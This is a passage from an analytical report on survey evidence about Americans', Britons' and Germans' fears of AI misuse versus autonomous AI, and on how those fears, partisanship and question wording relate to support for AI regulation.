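Quinnipiac's press release reports the choice between humans and agents only for adults as a whole. A breakdown by party, age, sex or education would reliably show only large differences. If a third of the roughly 1,300 respondents belonged to one party, the margin of error on the lead for misuse in that party would be about 11 points, and the margin on the difference between two such parties' leads would be about 15 points. If misuse led by 25 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, for example, chance alone might explain the 12-point gap.

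Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports on 1,007 likely voters, of whom 55 were Hispanic. After accounting for the precision lost to weighting, the margin of error for a single percentage among those 55 people is about 18 points. Even the gap between Republicans (65 percent) and Democrats (56 percent) in support for government testing of AI models for dangerous uses is small enough to be due to chance.

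Democrats seem more worried about AI in general. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. The question doesn't separate misuse from autonomous AI. In the Politico poll, which asked about the destruction of humanity, the gap between Harris and Trump voters was only ten points.

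Party may have more influence on whom people expect to misuse AI. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found in a Public First poll that year that Republicans were more worried than Democrats about criminals using AI, government surveillance, and bias against people with different political views. Democrats were more worried about deepfakes of individuals and bias against marginalised groups. Both parties were about equally worried about misinformation and unemployment. The Biden administration was in office at the time, so Republicans' concern about surveillance may partly have been distrust of that government, and the pattern could have changed since.

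### Age and use of AI

Annenberg surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability panel in June and July 2026. The table gives the percentage of each group that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

| Group | The country | Jobs | Accuracy of news and information | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| Republicans | 36 | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 47 | 69 | 63 | 72 |
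| Aged 65 and over | 30 | 50 | 43 | 64 |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 54 | 58 | 57 | 68 |
| Had used AI many times or almost daily | 29 | 57 | 49 | 69 |

To be clearly more than chance, a gap has to be about 7 or 8 points between the parties, about 11 between the two age groups, and about 10 between users and non-users.

Frequent users were far less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country, but just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Using AI may reassure people about the technology without reassuring them about what companies will do with it. Or people who already liked AI may have been the ones who started using it. Greater use doesn't explain the age difference, because people under 30 used AI more than those over 65 but were more pessimistic.

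The parties differed most on jobs. In an earlier wave of the survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

These findings show who expects everyday harms, but none of the survey items separates fear of a criminal using a chatbot from fear of an AI agent acting alone. Inferring either fear from the answers would be risky. Young adults who are pessimistic about jobs, for instance, might blame employers or expect machines to outgrow human control.

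### Britain and other countries

British and American opinion look similar in some respects. *UK Compass*, a report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, describes a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025. Sixty-five percent thought AI was developing too fast, almost the same as the 64 percent that Ortutay and Sanders reported for the United States ten months later.

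Deepfakes stood out among 14 specific risks, with 51 percent of Britons extremely concerned and another 26 percent very concerned. They also stood out in YouGov's American ratings. A third or more of Britons were extremely concerned about privacy, children's safety and nuclear risk. Respondents thought loss of privacy was likely. They also worried about biological weapons and AI's involvement in nuclear control, but thought these risks were less likely.

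That is not enough to tell whether Britons would also rank misuse above autonomous AI. The survey measured concern about each risk separately, and respondents could have taken the nuclear item to mean either a system that launches missiles by itself or a government that uses such a system recklessly. The order of the two fears differed across the British surveys from 2023, so there is no stable British ranking to compare with Quinnipiac's.

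Concern varies with age differently in the two countries. In Britain, 78 percent of people aged 55 and over were concerned about AI's future, compared with 63 percent of those aged 18 to 24. The lowest figure was 58 percent, among people aged 35 to 44. In the United States, adults under 30 were slightly more concerned than adults in general on Pew's question about concern and excitement. British women were 10 points more likely than men to be concerned, and the gap reached 14 points for children's safety. Seventy-two percent of people from ethnic minorities were concerned about deepfakes, compared with 87 percent of White Britons.

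The British researchers argue that such characteristics predict attitudes less well than a person's general outlook on AI. They sorted people into six "mindsets" by how concerned and excited they were, whom they expected to benefit, and whether they thought AI was moving too fast. Voters leaving the Labour Party were more concerned about AI and perceived more risks than those staying. This fits the idea that general wariness contributes to many separate fears. If so, the people who fear misuse may mostly be the same people who fear autonomous AI.

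Translation also complicates comparisons beyond the English-speaking countries. In the large German survey, people most often mentioned whether humans can control AI. The obvious German verb for this is *kontrollieren*, which can mean to check or inspect as well as to have power over something. A German who wants somebody to *kontrollieren* an AI system may want it inspected, but an English translation could turn that into a fear of losing control.

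## Which fears go with support for which policies

People who fear misuse may back different policies from people who fear autonomous AI. Poll totals can't show whether they do, so researchers check whether more fearful respondents in the same survey also support a policy more.

### What a regression coefficient shows

The usual tool for this is regression, which fits an equation such as

support for a policy = a + b × perceived risk + c × trust + d × age

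to everyone's answers. The numbers b, c and d are coefficients. Researchers often express answers in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically are from the average. Suppose two people have the same level of trust and the same age, but one scores a standard deviation higher on perceived risk. If b is 0.5, the equation predicts that this person's support will be half a standard deviation higher.

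A regression coefficient linking a fear to support for a policy doesn't show that the fear causes the support. A woman who lost her job to software may fear AI and want it regulated because of that loss, so reassuring her about the danger might not change her view of the policy. Policy views can also influence fears, since someone who already wants to regulate technology companies may be quick to believe that their products are dangerous. Controlling for more traits helps only if the survey measured the ones that affect both fear and support.

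A campaign for a new law could use coefficients to find its likely supporters, but it would need an experiment to learn whether frightening other people would persuade them to support it.

### Slowing AI down and banning some of it

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of analysis on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey. The survey sampled 1,099 American adults from several online panels between May and July 2023, with quotas to match the census on age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and region.

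The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging respondents' agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four statements. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the other three were that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

They measured support for two levels of restriction. The weaker was slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. The stronger was a set of bans on smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience in machines. Average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans, both above the scale's midpoint of 4.

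The table shows the coefficients in standard deviations, after the researchers also accounted for demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government on AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |

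Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor. On the seven-point scales, someone whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher would be about 0.8 points more supportive of slowing AI down and nearly one point more supportive of bans. Adding perceived risk to an equation that already included trust raised the share of variation in support it explained from 28 to 46 percent for slowing down, and from 20 to 46 percent for bans.

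The relationship between trust in governments and support for slowing AI down changes direction when other attitudes are taken into account. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question that directly asked about trust in governments, people with more trust were less supportive (a correlation of −0.28). But these people also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself. Among people with similar levels of those other kinds of trust and of perceived risk, those who trusted governments more were slightly more supportive (a coefficient of +0.08).

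Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may have inflated the coefficients for perceived risk, because agreeing with any of the four risk statements or three ban statements meant more fear or more support. It would have affected the slowdown measure less, since one of that measure's three statements opposed regulation. This could partly explain why perceived risk predicted support for bans more strongly than support for a slowdown. On average, though, respondents were fairly consistent. Their agreement with supporting regulation (4.9) and with opposing it (3.4) added up to 8.3, and perfectly consistent answers would add up to 8.

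The survey measured perceived risk in general, which is its main limit for comparing fear of misuse with fear of autonomous AI. The statement "Robots/AIs may be harmful" sounds like it is about machines acting by themselves, but someone worried about scammers could easily agree with it. The policies were also general or aimed at very advanced AI. None was directed at criminals, so a respondent who feared only misuse had no obvious way to show support for a policy against it.

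### Choosing between proposals in seven countries

Real policies involve trade-offs that respondents don't face when they simply agree that AI should slow down. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, July 2026) used a conjoint experiment to see which trade-offs people would make. The survey, conducted in December 2025, covered 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

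Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. A pair could look like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the regulation | Government authorities | Technology firms |
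| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. A single choice can't show whether someone who picked Proposal 1 wanted safety, distrusted technology firms or preferred national rules. But the features varied at random, so across more than 128,000 pairs, the proposals for safety and those for innovation were on average the same in other respects. Any difference in how often people chose them must come from the purpose.

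People chose about 56 percent of the proposals aimed at safety and 44 percent of those aimed at innovation. This 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. Based on these figures, people chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time when the purposes differed. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

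The preference was milder in the ratings, where proposals for safety scored only about 0.2 points higher than those for innovation on the seven-point scale. Both scored above the midpoint. Most people apparently wanted some of each and leaned towards safety when they had to choose.

The size of the preference varied widely between countries. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with a minus sign where people had the opposite preference.

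| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

The preference for safety in India and China is small enough to be due to chance, so it can't be assumed to hold in every country. American respondents preferred safety more strongly than the seven-country average.

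Many respondents answered carelessly. About 39 percent failed a demanding attention check, and respondents picked the first proposal 56 percent of the time, a bias about as large as the preference for safety. The order bias doesn't distort the comparison, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. Excluding those who failed the check made the preferences slightly stronger, if anything.

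### Who preferred safety most

Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, who found its consequences unpredictable, and who expected it to affect them personally for the worse. This preference was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Left-right ideology made little difference.

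These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result. The experiment randomized which proposals people saw, so it can show that a safety purpose causes people to choose a proposal. The link between thinking AI is risky and preferring safety is only a correlation, because that belief was not randomized. Making people more afraid of AI might not make them value safety more.

The correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation depends on how a survey measures it. Before the experiment, after Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for other traits, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points out of seven higher on agreement that AI requires regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. But people who placed themselves exactly in the middle agreed slightly less than those who saw an opportunity. Across all respondents, the simple correlation between perceived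 risk and support for regulation was 0.11. In the 2023 American survey, the correlation between perceived risk and policy support was 0.60 for slowing AI down and 0.64 for bans.

Several differences could explain this. The 2026 question put risk and opportunity at opposite ends of one scale, so someone who expected both enormous benefits and enormous dangers might have chosen the middle. Regulation in general is also less divisive than a ban, because even enthusiasts may want some rules. Finally, the correlation combines seven countries, including China, where people were the most optimistic about AI and the most supportive of regulating it.

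The study has the same limit as the American survey. Its risk question didn't distinguish harm by people from harm by AI systems, and "people's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from either. The study's questions about regulation covered its purpose, who should develop it and where it should apply, so they can't show whether people who fear autonomous AI prefer a pause to licensing, for example.

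The choice of domain made little difference. Safety led by 12 points in both the workplace and policing and by 14 in warfare, although people might be expected to think most about machines that kill without human control when asked about warfare. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, similarly found that people mostly judge military AI as they judge AI in general. But they were more critical of fully autonomous lethal uses, so people seem to care about autonomy when a question specifies it. Such weapons involve both human use and AI autonomy, so this isn't purely a fear of autonomous AI.

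### A network of German opinions

One study has separate measures of the two fears. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over, which the polling firm Forsa conducted for the German government in June 2023.

The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each answer to the others that directly help predict it. An algorithm builds the network mostly from the data. The researchers can then fix one answer, such as a strong fear of AI, and calculate how the probabilities of all the others change.

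About 90 percent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The fear that AI will become uncontrollable explained almost none of the variation in that answer (0.4 percent). It had much more to do with whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were strict enough:

| "I fear AI will become uncontrollable" | EU rules not strict enough | EU rules appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 17% | 55% |
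| Somewhat disagree | 14% | 64% |
| Somewhat agree | 28% | 54% |
| Strongly agree | 48% | 35% |

People with the strongest fear were about three times as likely as those who disagreed to find the rules too weak. Only 23 percent of respondents had heard of the rules before, so most were probably judging them by their general feelings about AI rather than by their content.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that this fear explains 87.7 percent of the variation in opinions about the EU rules. That can't be the share of all the variation between people, because the percentages in the table imply that fear of uncontrollable AI accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in whether people call the rules too weak. The 87.7 percent is presumably a share of only the variation that the network can predict.

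The arrows don't prove causation either, because the survey questioned everyone only once. The researchers ruled out some directions in advance, such as opinions about AI influencing age or voting intention. But dissatisfaction with weak rules could make people fear that AI will become uncontrollable, or the fear could make them dissatisfied.

### Both fears in the same model

The German survey also asked people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, to explain why in their own words. Coders sorted the reasons into detailed categories, which Cremaschi and colleagues grouped into five themes. One theme combined misuse, ethical concerns and inadequate regulation, and another covered loss of control, autonomy or freedom. The researchers then built a separate network for these respondents that included both themes.

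Mentioning misuse and mentioning loss of control each explained 0.0 percent of the variation in support for legal requirements on AI. Voting intention and opinions about the EU rules explained much more.

The two fears could still be related to policy support. This group had at most about 950 people, and over 90 percent of them supported legal requirements, which leaves fewer than a hundred opponents to compare with supporters. When nearly everyone supports a policy, no fear can predict support well. People who didn't mention loss of control may also have feared it. Grouping misuse with inadequate regulation is another problem, because a complaint about weak laws is already close to a policy opinion.

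In the German results, mentioning loss of control explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in opinions about the EU rules, although the rating of fear about uncontrollable AI was the strongest predictor of those opinions in the full sample. The two measures appeared in different networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a study could easily miss a link by measuring the fear too crudely.

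No published study appears to have entered fear of misuse and fear of autonomous AI in one model to predict support for specific policies such as testing before release, licensing, liability, export controls or a pause. Related studies ask different questions:

- *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found that 62 percent of participants in Germany and 64 percent in Spain supported "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research. It tested whether traits such as altruism, willingness to take risks and beliefs about AI's economic effects predicted that support, but not fear of misuse or of autonomous AI.
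- Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, examined how Europeans' perceptions of AI risk relate to who they think should do the regulating.
- *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American study, combined eight concerns into one scale. They included scam calls that trick people into revealing credit card details, which are misuse, and losing a job to AI, which is an everyday harm.

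### Why researchers combine the fears, and how to separate them

People who are worried about one of these risks tend to be worried about the others, so combining the concerns into one scale measures general worry more reliably than any single question. In the American study, the eight concerns had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, where values near 1 mean that the answers rise and fall together closely. Clearer Thinking ran a factor analysis, which looks for common patterns behind many answers, and also found a single dominant pattern among its 16 concerns.

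But a combined scale makes it impossible to tell which fear goes with which policy. When two fears are strongly correlated, few people hold only one of them, and those few provide most of the information about how the fears differ. If both fears are in standard deviations and equally reliable, the precision of the comparison is approximately

margin of error on the gap between two coefficients = 1.96 × √( 2 × (1 − R²) / ( n × (1 − r) ) )

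where R² is the share of variation the model explains, n is the number of respondents and r is the correlation between the two fears. With 1,099 respondents and an R² of 0.46, as in the American survey from 2023, a correlation of 0.6 gives a margin of about 0.10. The survey could then tell a coefficient of 0.35 for one fear from 0.20 for the other. If the correlation were 0.9, the margin would be about 0.19 and the same difference could be chance.

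An ordinary national poll may therefore be large enough to show which fear goes with support for which policy, as long as the fears are no more closely related than the disaster ratings that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected. The poll would have to describe both dangers as equally severe. It would also have to ask about policies that address one danger much more than the other, which safety tests before release do not do.

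A conjoint experiment could separate the policies more clearly. It could randomly vary whether a proposal requires companies to verify their customers' identities, which mainly addresses misuse, and whether it requires them to prove that they can shut down their agents, which mainly addresses loss of control. If people who fear misuse more gave extra weight to identity checks, and people who fear autonomous AI more gave extra weight to the shutdown requirement, the two fears would go with support for different policies. If both groups weighted the requirements alike, general worry about AI would probably predict their policy views better than the particular danger they fear.

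## How the wording of policy questions changes support

Policy questions that mention a danger offer another way to compare the two fears. If more people backed the same rule when told it would keep AI under human control than when told it would stop terrorists, loss of control would be the more persuasive reason for it. In June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels about policies against both dangers, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. The table lists the poll's three statements about control and its two clearest questions about misuse.

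| Policy | Danger | Support or agree | Oppose or disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | Control | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Control | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | Control | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Required tests before release, including against weaponisation by bad actors | Misuse | 71% | 13% | 16% |
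| Government testing for national security risks such as bioweapons | Misuse | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The control items are between 11 and 27 points ahead, but this doesn't show that control is the stronger argument.

### Why the two sets of items aren't comparable

The items on losing control of AI asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that encourages agreement, and gave no opposing argument. One statement combined the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" with a call for Congress to address it. A voter who doubted the risk but had no objection to Congress looking into it could only agree, disagree or say "not sure" to the whole statement. The misuse items described a policy and then summarised the case for and against it. For example, voters asked about required tests read that opponents thought the tests would slow innovation and give the government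 too much control.

The policies also differ in how many drawbacks they seem to have. An off switch sounds as if it has none, and the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the item didn't specify a mechanism. Using the off switch could mean revoking customers' access to a model or cutting the power to a data centre. Someone could want an off switch and still oppose a law that lets a federal official use it.

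More voters were unsure about the misuse items, which explains part of the gap. Among those who gave an opinion, 91 percent agreed with the statement about smarter-than-human AI and 85 percent supported the tests against weaponisation, so the smallest gap shrinks from 11 points to about 7.

Support for the two misuse items differs by 12 points, although both concern testing before release and both came with arguments on each side. This is possibly because government experts would do the testing in the less popular version, while companies would do it in the other. The details of a policy can apparently change support by as much as the difference between some of the control and misuse items.

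The agree/disagree format alone probably doesn't explain the high agreement with AIPI's control statements. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), sponsored by the technology trade association TechNet, asked 1,978 registered voters whether they agreed with a series of one-sided statements, most of them in favour of a single national AI standard. Agreement ranged from 60 to 71 percent, well below the 82 to 86 percent for AIPI's statements. But state and federal jurisdiction is a drier subject than losing control of machines, and 16 to 22 percent of respondents had no opinion on each statement.

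Support for controlling AI varies among surveys that let people choose between positions. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI, rated reasons for and against developing it, and then chose among several positions. Sixty-four percent said that it should never be built, or only after developers had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. That is 18 points below the 82 percent who agreed with AIPI's similar statement, though the surveys also differed in date and in whom they sampled. In the institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), however, more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI when 1,004 likely voters were given pairs of opposing statements in February 2026. Support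 for control can therefore exceed 80 percent without an agree/disagree question, although much depends on how attractive the opposing statement is.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The most lopsided result in AIPI's poll came from a question that didn't separate human misuse from autonomous AI. Seventy-eight percent chose mandatory "guardrails" for advanced AI, and 8 percent chose no regulation. The guardrails option mentioned preventing AI both from creating bioweapons and from evading human control, so a voter could have chosen it for either reason.

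The other option also helps to explain the margin. Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Even many people who dislike regulation might hesitate to choose that. AIPI used the same options in other pairings, and did the same with data centres in the voter's own community:

| Winning option | Losing option | Result |
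|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for advanced AI | No regulation | 78–8 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63–17 |
| Guardrails for advanced AI | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66–21 |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | Local data centres, no AI rules | 73–6 |
| No new local data centres | Local data centres, no AI rules | 57–21 |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | No new local data centres | 47–38 |

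Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when the rival option included safeguards. Support for banning more powerful AI fell further, from 63 to 21 percent. A journalist could therefore report either majority or minority support for each ban among voters, depending on which version of the question they cited.

If everyone answered both questions about data centres, at least 19 percent of voters chose the ban only when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules. Their answers can be consistent, because someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least would choose a ban over no rules but guardrails over a ban.

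The order of the options can't easily explain the falls in support either. In the published questionnaire, each ban is listed second in the question where it wins and first in the question where it loses. Respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment tended to pick the first proposal they saw, and a similar tendency here would have made the falls smaller.

Safety may not be the only reason voters supported the safeguards. The data-centre version included job protections such as worker retraining, so some may have chosen it because they were worried about unemployment.

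The institute's report overstates one of these results. It describes 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans as accepting a local data centre with guardrails, but the only other option in that question was a data centre without AI rules. When voters could also refuse the data centre, 44 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose the version with guardrails.

Support for international cooperation follows a similar pattern across pollsters. *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) found that 77 percent favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, in a February 2026 survey of 2,509 adults. AIPI asked about shared safety standards and included the objection that China would continue developing AI without restrictions. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries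 and acting independently.

| Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, treaty | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| AIPI, shared standards with arguments for and against | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Fox News, coordinate or act independently | 51% | about 60% | about 40% |

The gap between the parties grows from 4 points to roughly 20. Acting independently is a familiar theme in Republican foreign policy, and the Fox News question let voters choose it without rejecting AI safety. The institute's question listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control as reasons to cooperate, yet it got 22 points less support than the treaty. Mentioning both human misuse and loss of control evidently doesn't guarantee a large majority.

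### Democrats and Republicans

The parties are close on most of AIPI's items, and which one is more supportive depends on the question.

| Policy | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% |
| Safety review, rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |
| Focus on safety review, rather than AI opportunity | 74% | 62% |
| Guaranteed "off switch" | 88% | 83% |
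| Tests against weaponisation by bad actors | 72% | 72% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
| Controls on AI exports to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

The poll included roughly 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans. After allowing for weighting, a gap between the parties has to be nearly 10 points on most items, or about 7 on the off switch, to be clearly more than chance. The 11-point gap on export controls is large enough, but the gaps on security testing and the off switch are not.

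The widest partisan gap in the institute's study is 17 points, on banning more powerful AI when the alternative is no regulation. The institute says the gap on export controls is the widest, but its figures include wider ones.

Party differences don't consistently fit a pattern in which Republicans respond more to misuse, especially by foreign enemies, and Democrats more to loss of control. The parties equally supported tests against weaponisation, and two questions about government checks on advanced models for cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks fit the pattern even less well. Republicans were 9 points more supportive than Democrats when asked whether they supported government testing, but Democrats were 12 points more supportive when the choice was between reviewing models and helping companies develop AI quickly. The gap between the parties therefore shifted by 21 points, with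 a margin of error of roughly 14.

The difference may come from who would do the testing. The question that Republicans liked more described work that the federal government was already doing under President Trump. In the poll, 94 percent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of the presidency, so some may have objected to his administration doing the testing rather than to testing itself. The other question set safety against business interests, a more familiar division between the parties.

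### The pause questions of 2023

A three-way test from 2023 roughly shows how much a counterargument affects support. That spring, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov told 20,810 adults about the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69 percent supported a six-month pause.

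Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings to test whether citing only the letter's supporters had influenced this result. One group was asked the question without any arguments, another was given the original version, and the third was given the original version plus critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

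Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) ran its own version with 2,444 adults from Prolific, using a statistical model to make the results representative. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter, and added that others disagreed.

| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
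| YouGov, first poll, letter and its warning | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, second poll, question only | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter and its warning | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll, letter, warning and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% |

Adding the critics lowered support by one point. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on that difference is at least 7 points, so the true effect could range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. The result is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one.

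If a counterargument had the same effect on AIPI's control statements, it would lower agreement by 8 points at most, and the off switch would still poll well ahead of government testing. But YouGov didn't test every difference between those two items, because it asked all three groups whether they supported or opposed the same policy.

Support for a pause under the original wording fell from 69 percent in YouGov's first poll to 61 percent in its second. That eight-point fall is larger than any difference between the three wordings. Fading news coverage may partly explain it, since the first poll took place soon after the letter came out. YouGov also asked different questions before the pause question, about AI overtaking human intelligence in the first poll and about causes of human extinction in the second.

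Rethink Priorities suggests that its survey may have found less support because its wording was more neutral. The survey also offered a neutral answer, which 20 percent chose, but this seems mostly to have replaced "not sure", since the share who took no side was only about 4 points higher than in YouGov's version with critics. The rest of the difference could come from the wording, the sample or the date.

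In the same survey, Rethink Priorities found 70 percent support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question that January and found 55 percent support. If nearly identical wording can produce results 15 points apart, the 9-point gap between Rethink Priorities and YouGov is weak evidence about the effect of more neutral wording.

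### A survey with the arguments included

Most polls give each side a sentence or two. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland instead has respondents read a briefing and judge a series of arguments before deciding. Its 2025 briefing mentioned both the fear that bad actors might use AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons systems and the fear that highly autonomous programs might become impossible for humans to control. It added that other experts found these concerns exaggerated.

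According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the 1,202 respondents rated how convincing they found arguments for and against most proposals before giving their own view. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material.

| Proposal | Found arguments for it convincing | Found arguments against it convincing | Favoured it |
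|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes decisions about loans, jobs, medical coverage and so on | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% |
| Disclosure of how companies trained such AI | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% |
| Treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% |

Every argument convinced a majority. On government tests, the opening argument in favour convinced 83 percent and the opening argument against convinced 60 percent, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. Some people may call any well-written argument convincing, but many probably saw a real drawback and supported the proposal anyway. The 79 percent support for government tests is therefore better evidence of considered support than a similar result for a statement presented without arguments.

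When respondents rated the same proposal for government tests from 0 to 10, 70 percent placed it above 5 and 15 percent chose exactly 5, which the questionnaire labelled "just tolerable". At least some of those who favoured the tests were therefore lukewarm about them.

The survey is less useful for comparing misuse with autonomous AI. The deepfake proposals deal with misuse, and the weapons treaty comes closest to autonomous AI. The treaty had 6 points less support, but it would also have let a United Nations agency inspect American weapons, which some people would oppose whatever they thought of AI. The tests mostly covered everyday harms such as biased decisions and poor data protection, but they also covered hacking.

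The survey also cannot show what the arguments changed, because no comparison group answered without them. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) took its questions from earlier in-depth surveys that included briefings and arguments, which suggests that its respondents saw a shorter version. In February 2026, 78 percent favoured government tests, almost the same as the year before, so the arguments on each side may have cancelled out or had little effect. Support for the weapons treaty rose from 74 to 79 percent, but opinion could have changed for other reasons.

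### Does support persist across framings?

The AI Policy Institute argues in its report that support for oversight persists however a question is worded. Across the eight questions it cites, support ranged from 59 percent for national security testing to 78 percent for guardrails over no regulation. On every question, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two.

However, the AI Policy Institute doesn't appear to have assigned these framings at random. The report's methodology mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people answer different versions, but the published results don't mark any of the eight items as going to only part of the sample. The institute's web summary lists 1,007 respondents for the set, which is the whole sample, so apparently every voter surveyed answered all eight items, including six in a row.

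People who have just supported one safety review may support the next for the sake of consistency, and they may still have the earlier arguments in mind. The policy, the arguments and often the alternative also changed from item to item, so the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of framing.

The report also says that its central questions included the argument against regulation. But the question that produced the 78 percent described two approaches to voters and gave no argument against guardrails. Several of the other seven questions did include objections, such as red tape and slower innovation, and majorities still favoured oversight.

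The institute's claim therefore holds in a limited form. Majorities backed eight different kinds of oversight, so no single loaded phrase can have produced the result. However, the same organisation wrote all eight questions, and they may share a slant that another sponsor's questions wouldn't have. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions, and the results closely matched. This makes it less likely that the panel skewed the results, but the check couldn't detect a slant in the questions because YouGov used identical wording.

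The dispute over state AI laws shows how far results can diverge when different organisations write the questions:

- **TechNet** asked voters to choose between one national policy and "50 individual states" making their own, and 71 percent chose the national policy. After a long series of statements about China, start-ups and conflicting laws, this rose to 75 percent.
- **AIPI** offered a middle position. Sixteen percent said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20 percent would let them set their own rules, and 50 percent would let them act until Congress passes a federal law.
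- **The Institute for Family Studies** asked whether Congress should use a defence spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports 19 percent in support and 57 percent opposed.
- **Annenberg** asked who should take the lead. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52 percent said the federal government, 15 percent said the states and 33 percent were not sure.

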